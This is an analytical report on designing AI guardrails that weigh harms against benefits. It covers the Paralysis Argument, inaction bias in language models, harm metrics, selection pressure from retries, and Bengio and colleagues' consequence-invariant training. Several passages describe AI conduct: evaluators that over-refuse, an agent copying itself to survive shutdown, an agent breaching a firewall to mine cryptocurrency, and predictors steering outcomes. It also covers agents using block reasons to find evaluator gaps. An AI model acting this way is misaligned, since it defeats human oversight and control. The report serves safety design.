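Giving extra weight to harm done, even without ignoring harm allowed, can lead to absurd results. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, derive from it a duty to do as little as possible. They offer this as a challenge to common moral views, not as advice. The argument has six premises:

1. Ordinary acts have many remote effects, good and bad, that nobody can foresee.
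2. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm.
3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons for doing an equal amount of good.
4. Reasons for doing good are not stronger than reasons for allowing the same good to happen.
5. Under uncertainty, people should choose the act whose possible outcomes are best on average, after weighting them by these reasons.
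6. The remote effects of an act matter more in total than its foreseeable ones.

The first premise is more plausible than it sounds. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other traffic, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg that day. A different child is born, grows up and drives a car. That person and their descendants will cause some fatal accidents that would not have happened otherwise, and other accidents won't happen because different people are on the road.

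To support the fourth premise, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine that you can use a single vial of a drug to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. You should clearly let the five be saved, which would be hard to explain if doing good yourself counted for much more morally than letting others do it.

If harm done has extra weight, saving an equal number of remote lives does not cancel out the remote deaths an action causes. Suppose a drive to the supermarket eventually causes 100 deaths and prevents 100 others, while staying at home allows 100 deaths and 100 rescues. If harm done has twice the weight of everything else, driving scores −200 + 100 = −100 and staying at home scores −100 + 100 = 0. The trip would have to save more than 100 lives in foreseeable ways to be justified. In general, if harm done has k times the usual weight and there are N remote deaths and N remote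 rescues, the foreseeable benefit must exceed (k − 1) × N. This threshold falls to zero only when k is 1, which means giving up the asymmetry.

A veto-only evaluator is even more vulnerable to this problem because it gives no weight to benefits. If it could trace the remote effects of actions, it would find that nearly every action eventually leads to a death, and it would block nearly everything. More accurate long-range forecasts would therefore make it less useful. In practice, designers avoid this by having the evaluator look only for certain harms, usually ones that occur soon after the action. That is sensible, but they need a principled reason for the limits they choose.

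### Replies that an evaluator could adopt

James Lenman holds that effects nobody could foresee are morally irrelevant. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foreseeable" means. It can't mean "above a fixed probability", because with a cut-off of 1%, a person could ignore a 0.9% chance that pressing a button would kill somebody, and also a 0.9% chance that it would kill a million people. An evaluator with a fixed threshold has the same fault. Lowering the cut-off as the stakes rise removes the fault, but the rule then just weighs probability against severity, which the paralysis argument already does.

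Another reply excludes harm that results from somebody else's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms dealer who sells weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them on civilians. The dealer contributes to the harm even though somebody else does the killing. An evaluator could not adopt this exclusion either, because it would have to approve requests for malware on the grounds that the attacker decides whether to use it.

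Some philosophers think that an act does harm only if every link between the act and the harm is of the right kind. A chain of events that runs for centuries seems unlikely to meet this condition. But someone who kills a person by pressing a button on a mysterious machine has done harm, however complicated the machine is. An evaluator that used this condition would also excuse an agent for causing harm in a roundabout way, and a capable agent might learn to cause harm that way.

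Staying still can also be a way of doing harm. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of another person, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay where you are, you harm her rather than merely allow her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen regard such cases as unusual. That is probably true for people, but they are more common for machines that stop halfway through a task. Examples include a car stopped in an ambulance's path and an agent that stops after taking a database offline. An evaluator should therefore not treat stopping as harmless just because the machine is no longer acting.

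The most useful reply, from Unruh (2023) in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, is that the special reason against doing harm does not apply when an act raises nobody's risk of harm in advance. The trip to the supermarket will be bad for some people, but beforehand it is no more likely to harm any given person than to help them. The deaths it remotely causes and prevents then have equal weight and cancel out. LawZero's comparison of acting with abstaining has much the same effect, since unforeseeable harms are about as likely whether the AI acts or abstains.

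MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a similar reply and rejected it because of a case by Kamm. In that case, a community buys an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian when that saves more people inside. Everyone is equally likely to need the ambulance or to be in its way, so buying it improves everyone's chances of survival, yet using it still seems wrong.

This is a good objection to approving whole policies by their average effect on each person, but an evaluator that checks individual actions could avoid it. When the ambulance is about to hit somebody, that person's risk has risen almost to certainty, so the constraint applies and the evaluator should block the manoeuvre. An ordinary drive to the supermarket doesn't raise anyone's risk nearly that much. The evaluator would need to estimate the risk to each affected person or group, which is harder than estimating the chance of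 a single harmful event.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to reply that an act's expected remote benefits may outweigh the remote harm if the act aims to improve the very long-term future, for example by making human extinction less likely. They accept that this would require people to devote nearly everything they do to the long-term future. This reply is the least suitable for an evaluator, because the evaluator would have to judge every action by its contribution to a distant goal.

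### Language models that prefer inaction

Many evaluators are language models, and these may lean towards inaction even if their developers never intended it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models to advise people on realistic dilemmas or to answer as a person would. Their first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall result against a moral rule. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

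In the dilemmas about moral rules, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more strongly than the human participants did. Cheung and colleagues found this again in a second study with 490 people. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, a tendency the human participants did not show.

A preference for inaction isn't necessarily a bias, because sometimes the action is wrong. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a bias towards inaction from an objection to the action itself by asking about each dilemma in two ways. In one example, a patient might benefit from an operation. One version asks whether to arrange it, and the other says it is already scheduled and asks whether to cancel it. A model that favours the operation should answer yes and then no, and a model that opposes it should answer no and then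 yes. A model that answers no both times recommends doing nothing in both cases, even though this leads to opposite outcomes for the same patient.

Lee and colleagues put 218 such pairs to eight models.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
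| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

In all three families with two sizes (the number before "B" is billions of parameters), the larger model was less biased towards inaction. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so the bias may have shrunk further, though this is an extrapolation. The bias might also reverse, since Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action both times over three times as often as it chose inaction both times.

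The percentages overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues began with 657 usable pairs and kept those where a model gave opposite answers when arguing from different moral theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. The rate of double inaction, averaged over the eight models, was about 30% in the pairs they kept, 17% in a random sample of all the pairs and 12% in a sample of the rejected ones.

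Choosing inaction in the test always means answering "no", which is also a flaw that matters for evaluators, since a model that simply tends to say "no", as most of those in Cheung and colleagues' second study did, would appear to prefer inaction. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were also highly sensitive to changes in wording as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

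An evaluator that tends to answer "no" will produce false blocks if the developer asks "Is this action acceptable?" and missed harms if the developer asks "Should this action be blocked?" Developers could check for this tendency by asking both questions about the same actions and counting contradictions. They could also vary the starting point, for example by asking whether to restart a server and then whether to cancel a restart that is already scheduled.

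Lee and colleagues reduced the bias towards inaction with prompts that told models to consider moral principles before answering yes or no. Sometimes the prompts made the models favour action in both versions instead. A developer who measured only the drop in needless inaction would not notice this change, which could lead an evaluator to miss more harms.

### How the default changes what counts as harm

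One way to make an evaluator count omissions is to write them into its definition of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure how good an outcome is for a person by its utility, and choose a default utility d, which represents a normal or acceptable outcome. Suppose a choice causes an outcome with utility u, and a different choice would have led to utility u′. The harm is then

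min(d, u′) − u,

or zero if this is negative. When there are several alternatives, the largest result counts.

The choice being judged for harm can be an omission. Suppose a working server has a utility of 1, a broken one has a utility of 0, and an evaluator blocks a repair that was certain to succeed. If the default is a working server, the block does a harm of 1. If the default is a broken server, because the server was broken when the evaluator blocked the repair, the block does no harm.

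Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can prescribe medication or operate. Medication keeps the patient stable without curing them, which has a utility of 0.5. Surgery either cures the patient, with a utility of 1, or kills them, with a utility of 0. If the chance of death is 10%, surgery has the higher average utility, at 0.9, but which treatment is less harmful depends on the default.

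| Default | Harm from medication | Expected harm from surgery | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health (1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | Surgery |
| Stable on medication (0.5) | 0 | 0.05 | Medication |

Harm here is the shortfall below the default, as in Beckers and colleagues' discussion of the example. Their full formula gives 0.45 and 0.05 in the first row, so surgery is still less harmful.

For defaults between these two, medication does a harm of d − 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of d × p, where p is the chance of death. Surgery is less harmful when

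p < (d − 0.5) / d.

The highest acceptable risk is 50% if d is 1, about 17% if d is 0.6, and zero if d is 0.5. When d is 0.5, medication still ranks above surgery even if surgery kills only one patient in a million. Choosing a default therefore also sets a risk threshold, and a developer who uses the current situation as the default sets a very strict one, perhaps without noticing.

Beckers and colleagues defend the lower default for a patient who has grown used to the medication. Such a patient may reasonably refuse to risk death when a good enough outcome is certain. But that decision is the patient's own, whereas a developer who sets an evaluator's default decides for everyone the system affects, including people whose present condition is not good enough.

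A default based on current circumstances can also give the right answer. In another example, a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that everybody stays in their current state of health, and conclude that leaving Billy alone harms nobody. This seems to require treating the five deaths as part of the normal course of events. Yet they object to the same reasoning in ordinary medicine, where it would mean that a doctor who treats no patients harms nobody. Billy's right to his own organs, which is Quinn's explanation, probably accounts for more of the difference between the cases than the default does.

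The default can also be a range, where outcomes below it are harms, outcomes above it are benefits, and outcomes within it are neither. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a child's birthday present that is expected to cost between $15 and $20, where only a cheaper present does harm. An evaluator could use a range to count harms of omission without treating every missed benefit as a harm. Refusing a repair would count as a harm because it leaves people without a service they depend on, but refusing a joke would not, because it leaves them roughly where they were.

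### Trading benefit against harm

A rule can instead leave the definition of harm alone and compare it with the benefit. The standard rule in medicine, which Dawid and Senn defend, is to treat if patients do better on average with the treatment than without it. This amounts to requiring a positive net benefit, as the break-even formula does. Mueller and Pearl seem to favour a stricter rule, which Beckers and colleagues write as

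Pr(benefit) > (1 + λ) × Pr(harm).

Benefit here means that a patient recovers with treatment and would have died without it, and harm means the reverse. The parameter λ ≥ 0 sets how much extra weight harm gets. At λ = 0 the rule is the standard one, and at λ = 1 the treatment must save more than two patients for each one it kills.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) propose a more general version, which maximises U − λh, where U is the expected utility of an action and h is the harm it does compared with a default action. They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

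| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Saved by the treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Killed, but would have lived untreated | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Score at λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Score at λ = 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The table assumes that a patient's response to treatment is independent of whether they would have survived without it. Beckers and colleagues prefer to compare all three options with each other. On their account, Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die but would have lived with Treatment 2, and Treatment 2 harms the 20% it kills.

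They object that Richens and colleagues' default makes withholding treatment harmless, so no treatment would be preferable to Treatment 2. That would follow if Richens and colleagues' rule only minimised harm, but it also counts expected utility, and it favours Treatment 2 over no treatment whenever λ is below 3. An evaluator could likewise keep "do nothing" as its default action and still give proper weight to omissions, provided its calculation includes the benefit of acting and λ is moderate.

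This rule is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other option. For both treatments, a trial would show 80% survival with treatment and 50% without it. From those figures alone, the share of all patients who are killed by the treatment but would have lived without it could be anything from 0% to 20%. An evaluator using this rule would need to understand how an action works as well as its average result, whereas the standard rule needs only the averages.

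The four invented actions from the start of the report show the effects of different rates. Here, an action's benefit includes any loss it prevents.

| Action | Benefit | Expected harm | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, modest risk | 10 | 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Nearly pointless, small risk | 0.1 | 0.5 | Block | Block | Block |
| Repair of an existing fault | 6 | 2 | Pass | Pass | Block |
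| Small benefit, possible catastrophe | 10 | 5,000 | Block | Block | Block |

An evaluator that doubles the weight of harm still makes the right decisions, so it can be fairly cautious without blocking the repair. At four times the weight, it blocks the repair, because the repair's benefit is only three times its expected harm.

Moral philosophy doesn't supply a single rate for weighing harm caused against harm prevented. A forum essay, *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, treats the extra weight on causing harm as a ratio, so that killing one person to save three is wrong but killing one to save billions is permissible. Most people think it wrong to drive over one person to reach and save five others, which suggests a rate above 5. At that rate, a doctor could not offer Treatment 2, which saves four patients for each one it kills. Yet a patient with no other option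 would be foolish to refuse it, because it raises the chance of survival from 50% to 80%.

The difference is that each patient who takes Treatment 2 bears its risk and stands to gain from it, while the person on the road only loses. This is Unruh's condition again, and it suggests that an evaluator should use at least two rates. If the people at risk are also the ones who would benefit, and they agree to the action, harm needs little or no extra weight. If an action puts other people at risk, a much higher rate is reasonable. A coding assistant repairing a user's program could then take much greater risks with that user's own files than with a stranger's.

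Rules that count benefits also have to deal with very small risks. Beckers and colleagues imagine a driverless car with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. They assign utilities of 1 to a fast trip, 0.9 to a slower one and −1,000,000 to a death, so the slower car has the higher average utility, at 0.4 compared with about zero. Most people in the example still want the faster car, and Beckers and colleagues model this by treating such tiny probabilities as zero. This would be a bad rule for an evaluator, even if it may describe how people choose for a single trip, because over ten million trips the faster fleet would kill about ten people and the slower one about five.

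A high rate does not protect against exaggerated benefits either. At λ = 1, an agent whose plan has an expected harm of 5,000 only has to persuade the evaluator that the benefit is more than 10,000. For possible catastrophes, it would be safer to also cap expected harm, whatever the claimed benefit. Few everyday actions would come near the cap, so it would rarely block anything worth doing.

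## Whether weighing benefits brings back goal pursuit

An evaluator that weighs benefits against harms can approve a risky repair, but designers left benefits out to avoid goal pursuit. Counting benefits brings back little goal pursuit if the evaluator can only pass or block one proposal at a time. The danger grows when the evaluator compares many proposals, when the agent can keep submitting proposals until one passes, or when training rewards the evaluator for outcomes.

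### Four powers

An evaluator could have four different powers, all of which involve predicting consequences.

| Power | Example with a faulty server |
|---|---|
| Block on predicted harm | The evaluator blocks a repair because it might lose data |
| Block unless the net benefit is positive | The evaluator passes the repair because the fault would do more damage |
| Rank many candidates by net benefit | The agent suggests 1,000 repairs and the evaluator picks one |
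| Propose or start actions to prevent harm | The evaluator notices the fault and repairs the server unasked |

Suppose an agent makes only one proposal, and the default happens if the evaluator blocks it. The probability of any other action is the probability that the agent proposes it multiplied by the probability that the evaluator passes it. The second probability can't exceed 1, so a veto can't make any action except the default more likely. This holds whether or not the evaluator weighs benefits. An evaluator biased towards a dangerous plan couldn't advance it until an agent proposed it.

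Counting benefits lets through some actions that a harm-only veto would stop, and a few of these may serve the agent's own goals. Suppose an agent proposes to copy itself to a second computer so that it can keep working if somebody shuts it down. The copy has a 5% chance of escaping supervision, which would cause a loss of 10,000, so the expected harm is 500. But the copy would make 200 future repairs worth 5 each, a benefit of 1,000. A harm-only veto with a 1% threshold would block the plan, while a net-benefit veto would allow it. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, including good ones, so an honest estimate of benefits will often favour it. Designers could address this by ignoring any benefit that depends on the agent's continued operation, or by capping expected harm.

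Ranking removes the protection that a single-proposal veto gives, because the action ranked first among 1,000 candidates becomes much more likely to happen. An evaluator that can start actions doesn't need an agent to suggest them, so it can pursue goals, which the veto-only design was meant to prevent. If its task is to prevent outages, for example, it has a reason to seek control of more servers and to avoid being switched off, since both would help with that task.

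### How strongly an evaluator selects

Selection can be measured in bits. If a share s of proposals survives, the selection is log₂(1/s) bits, the number of times the set of proposals must be halved to reach that share. The table assumes the evaluator's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The last column gives the average score of the actions that go ahead, in standard deviations above the average proposal.

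| Procedure | Selection | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the better half | 1 bit | 0.8 |
| Pick the best of 10 | 3.3 bits | 1.5 |
| Retry until a proposal is in the top 1% | 6.6 bits | 2.7 |
| Pick the best of 1,000 | 10 bits | 3.2 |
| Pick the best of 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 4.9 |

A harm-only veto selects as strongly as the 1% row if it passes only the 1% of proposals that look safest and the agent retries until one passes. A net-benefit veto that passes half of all proposals selects much less. Ignoring benefits therefore doesn't guarantee weak selection, and designers have to limit the retry loop as well as choose the evaluator's criterion.

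Retrying selects for actions that look harmless to the evaluator, including harmful ones it fails to catch. Suppose that out of every 1,000 proposals the evaluator blocks 990 and passes 10, of which 8 are safe and 2 are dangerous in a way it can't detect. With one attempt, the agent has a 0.2% chance of taking a dangerous action. With three attempts the chance is about 0.6%, and with unlimited attempts it is 20%.

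Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's evaluator allows three attempts at each step, and Claude Code turns to the user after three blocks in a row. Such limits help, but these agents are also told why each proposal was blocked. An agent that uses those reasons to choose its next proposal may find a gap in the evaluator in fewer attempts than you would expect from the pass rate.

Selection also builds up over a task. If the evaluator passes half the proposals at each of ten steps, and the agent retries after every block, the whole sequence has gone through 10 bits of selection, as much as picking the best of about 1,000 complete plans.

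Picking the top-scoring proposal from many favours the evaluator's mistakes along with good actions. Suppose its score for each proposal is the true net benefit plus an error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 proposals then has an average score of 4.6, but its true net benefit averages only 2.3. If the evaluator instead passes the higher-scoring half, the proposals that pass have an average true net benefit of about 0.56. Ranking gains about four times as much in this example, which is a strong reason to want it. But the example assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. If one proposal in 1,000 had an error of 20, that proposal would often win, whatever its true net benefit.

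Developers might also train the agent on the evaluator's verdicts, so that it learns to propose actions that pass. An agent trained on harm-only verdicts would learn to look harmless, while one trained on net-benefit scores would learn to maximise estimated benefit. The second case is ordinary reinforcement learning with the evaluator supplying the reward, so the agent would again be fully pursuing a goal, even if the evaluator's only power after deployment was to veto actions.

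### Training without regard to consequences

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues let consequences influence the guardrail's decisions, and in Remark 5.12 they call the guardrail "intentionally consequence-sensitive". But they try to keep consequences out of the training of the Predictor, which supplies the guardrail's probabilities.

LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to forecast the result. He can make sure his forecast is accurate by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A system that gains from accurate forecasts and can influence events could do the same.

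Requirement 3.36 therefore forbids any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of what its answers bring about. The ban covers predicted and desired effects as well as actual ones, and it also applies to choosing between saved versions of the model. Developers who deployed eight versions and kept the one with the best results would be applying 3 bits of selection for those results.

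The Predictor may still learn about consequences, because Remark 5.8 distinguishes predicting an outcome from being selected for causing it. For example, the Predictor can learn that a certain command usually deletes data, and training can correct its forecast if it differs from what the evidence supports. But training must not favour a Predictor because its answers led people to lose less data.

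An example in the paper shows that accuracy alone would not rule out steering. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. Publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move makes that forecast the true probability. If the Predictor gives 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, it will push the number to 10 in about 20 steps on average, and all its forecasts will be accurate.

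To exclude this, Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Pr(σQ → σQ′) = Pr(Q → Q′),

where Q → Q′ means that one training update turns Predictor Q into Predictor Q′. In other words, training must treat two Predictors alike if they differ only in which of two equally probable futures they favour.

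In the example, one such relabelling swaps up and down. A Predictor unaffected by the swap must pull the number down from 5 exactly as strongly as it pulls it up from −5, so it can't push the number towards 10 from both starting points. It could still push the number towards 0, because that behaviour is the same after the swap. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say that the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relationship to the simpler ban on training signals needs more study.

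A benefit estimate would fit this scheme fairly easily. The Predictor could answer a question like "If the agent restarts the server, will the records be available by noon?" without being rewarded for a particular answer. Ordinary code could then combine the probabilities with values for B, D and L chosen by people. Under Requirement 5.19, every selection outside the Predictor must follow explicit, audited criteria. The examples given include accuracy on fixed data, calibration and the Predictor's harm estimates, but not benefits. However, the list is not exhaustive, and a footnote leaves richer forms of agency to future work.

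The paper's safety theorem would not automatically cover a guardrail that counts benefits. Behind a harm-only guardrail, a Predictor is dangerous only if it underestimates harm, but behind a net-benefit guardrail it could also be dangerous by overestimating benefits. The paper requires training to give enough weight to questions about harm, and for a net-benefit guardrail, training would presumably also have to give enough weight to questions about benefits.

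Searching over many plans weakens the argument further. Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous Predictors to be rare because a serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors. But an agent that tries thousands of plans may find unrelated errors and coordinate them itself. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people intend. They reply that their definition need not be perfect, since it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. This is a good answer for the Predictor's training, but it doesn't help a system that uses the same definition to rank thousands of plans, because ranking puts optimisation pressure on the definition.

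LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* contrasts implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed, with explicit agency, such as a loop that prompts a model to keep acting until a task is done. Its example of implicit agency is an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened a connection through the firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Keeping goals in readable code has a clear advantage, because people can inspect and stop an explicit loop much more easily than a hidden drive. However, a ten-line loop can search through a million plans, and an auditor who has approved the code may have little idea which plan it will select.

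Developers will also be tempted to improve a net-benefit evaluator by rewarding it when the actions it approves turn out well. Such an evaluator might learn to approve only easy repairs, or to give forecasts that prompt staff to take extra care with the repairs it approves. The paper instead allows developers to record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run. The next Predictor then learns that a certain repair often fails, but is not rewarded for making repairs succeed. This is slower, and the records would still contain no outcomes for blocked actions.

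### The tool AI debate

People have argued since at least 2012 about whether an AI system can give useful advice about actions without becoming an agent. Karnofsky (2012), who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, for neglecting the distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car.

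The argument, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes tools and agents as two-step programs. In the first step, each calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. In the second, a tool summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually separate the two steps, so they could leave out the instruction to act. He saw no reason to expect deception from such a program, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world.

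*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* summarises the reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, who argued that tool AI is not simple to build and not obviously the best approach. Much of his reply concerned how the tool would explain its plan. If a system proposes a DNA sequence as a cure, nobody may be able to check the reasoning. The designers could require explanations that people understand, but the system would then have to choose explanations for their effect on the user. If it scores them by how well things turn out, a false explanation that leads the user to a good result may score higher than a true one.

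This objection is serious for an adviser that writes long reports, but weaker for an evaluator. A verdict of "pass" or "block" carries at most 1 bit of information, which leaves little room for persuasion. Choosing one of 16 standard reasons for a block adds at most 4 bits. An evaluator that writes a paragraph to the user could influence what the user does next, so designers who worry about manipulation should limit free-text explanations, even though explanations help agents and people find safer alternatives.

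Karnofsky's tool also selects far more strongly than a net-benefit veto does. It compares every action it can find and displays the best, which could easily be 20 bits of selection before a person sees anything. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan may be to give the tool more control, because a tool looking for the most effective plan should consider all its owner's resources, and the tool itself is one of the most powerful. A net-benefit veto would judge such a plan only if an agent proposed it.

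Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose to agents because agents will be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money. The commercial part of this prediction has held up well. Claude Code's users accepted nearly every permission prompt, and many turned the prompts off for convenience so that the agent could work alone, which removed the human step that made it a tool.

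Gwern's claim about intelligence matters more for Scientist AI, because its designers want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If agents learn faster because they can act and see the results, a Predictor trained on fixed data might fall behind. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system around the Predictor can search databases or run simulations and feed the results to the Predictor as information. They also expect the Predictor to retain the abilities that language models get from predicting text. Nobody has yet shown this with a Predictor trained the way they describe.

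*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the Predictor lacks goals only until somebody builds a loop around it, and that no theorem about training can prevent that. The draft is unsigned, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in Remark 3.40 that the overall system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not. A loop around an honest Predictor may still be safer than a loop around a model with hidden goals, so the objection doesn't refute the proposal. But it means that the absence of goal pursuit depends on what developers and their customers choose to build.

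The draft also mentions a published critique that a system can't infer causes without acting. That would be a problem for any evaluator that must estimate what an action would achieve. But a system can learn from experiments people have run, as a doctor learns from trials. The critique is stronger in new situations where nobody has tried the action.

### Two robot stories

Two stories by Isaac Asimov illustrate what can go wrong at either end of the range of powers an evaluator could have. His robots normally obey a First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The stories are fiction, not evidence about real systems, but each contains a useful argument.

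In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers have to expose themselves briefly to radiation, and their robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The rescues interrupt the work and ruin the robots. The manufacturer therefore supplies some robots with only the first half of the law, which forbids them to injure anyone but does not require them to prevent harm. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin points out that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight, so dropping it would not count as injuring anyone. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it.

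A veto-only evaluator has a similar weakness if it judges each step on the assumption that the agent will finish the job. If an agent takes a database offline and then stops, the evaluator has no further action to review. The evaluator can address this by estimating what the agent will probably do next, or by requiring a recovery program that runs without the agent.

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world economy keep the full law and apply it to humanity as a whole. They make small errors that damage the careers of people who oppose them, and Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The machines have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they have to protect their own position to prevent harm. They adopted the aim of staying in control, which nobody had given them, because they had a duty to prevent harm and the power to act on it.

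An evaluator with a net-benefit veto avoids the machines' route to control because it counts harms of omission only when an agent has proposed a way to prevent them. It will therefore do nothing about a disaster if no agent suggests a remedy. This is a serious drawback if the evaluator is the only system that has detected the danger, although it could be allowed to warn a person without being allowed to act.

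### Middle options

Designers can count some benefits without asking an evaluator to estimate all of them.

People could state the benefit of a task and leave the evaluator to judge only the harm. Ordinary code would then compare the two, so the evaluator would not judge what is worth doing. This goes further than the authorisation Claude Code looks for, because the user also says how much an action matters. Drug companies similarly supply the FDA with evidence of benefit.

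The main problem is that users can exaggerate benefits. Suppose an action has an expected harm of 5 and a true benefit of 3. A user in a hurry states a benefit of 10, and the action passes, for a net expected loss of 2. If large claims always get actions through, people will soon make them routinely. A company could give each team a fixed number of benefit points per week, but a team that used them all by Thursday would have none left for an emergency on Friday. People also can't state the benefit of actions they haven't thought of. And if the agent drafts the statement for the user to sign, the agent's own goals may again influence which actions pass.

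Another option is to set a different threshold for each kind of action, based on people's advance estimates of the typical stakes. This takes little compute and is easy to audit, and the evaluator still only predicts harm. It works badly when actions of the same kind differ greatly in value. Suppose that 95% of server restarts are routine, with B + D equal to 1, and 5% happen during an outage, when B + D is 50. The potential loss is 100 in both cases. If the evaluator can't tell the two apart and they are equally risky, the best single threshold is about 3.5%.

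| Restart | Risk | Break-even probability | Decision at 3.5% | Cost of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 3% | 1% | Pass | 2 |
| During an outage | 5% | 50% | Block | 45 |

A separate threshold for outages would fix this, but somebody has to anticipate the outage and make sure the system recognises it. San Francisco's power cut shows how a rule can work on ordinary days and fail when waiting becomes much more harmful. An agent might also learn to describe its actions so that they fall under the most lenient threshold.

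Short horizons limit goal pursuit more directly. If the evaluator counts only benefits that arrive within a day, long plans to gain resources or avoid being shut down get almost no credit. The agent that tried to copy itself could count perhaps one repair as a benefit, worth 5, against an expected harm of 500. The limit should apply only to benefits, because an evaluator that also ignored distant harms would approve actions that cause damage a week later.

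The resulting rule undervalues prevention. For example, a repair with an expected harm of 2 might prevent a loss of 1 per day for 30 days. With a one-day horizon, the evaluator counts a benefit of 1 and blocks the repair, which forfeits a net benefit of 28. The rule would also undervalue backups, maintenance and vaccination. A longer horizon counts more of their value but also gives more credit to plans for keeping control. A short horizon also does little to restrain an agent that can get a quick benefit by drastic means.

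The evaluator can also refer hard cases to a human, who can weigh benefits that it ignores. This person mainly has to say what an action is worth, whereas a mentor shows an agent what is safe. Asking makes sense only if the answer could change the decision and is worth more than the interruption. Suppose an action has an expected harm of 2 and is equally likely to have a benefit of 10 or 1, but the evaluator can't tell which. Allowing all such actions yields 3.5 on average. Asking first, and blocking those with a benefit of 1, yields 4 before subtracting the burden of the interruption. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if that burden is less than 0.5. If the expected harm were 20, the evaluator should block the action whatever the answer, so it would have no reason to ask.

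Escalation also takes time, and delay can be very harmful when D is growing. The person may have to rely on the agent's own account of the action, which brings back Yudkowsky's problem of a system choosing explanations for their effect. People also answer less carefully when a system asks too often, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study did, so each needless question probably makes the next answer a little less reliable.
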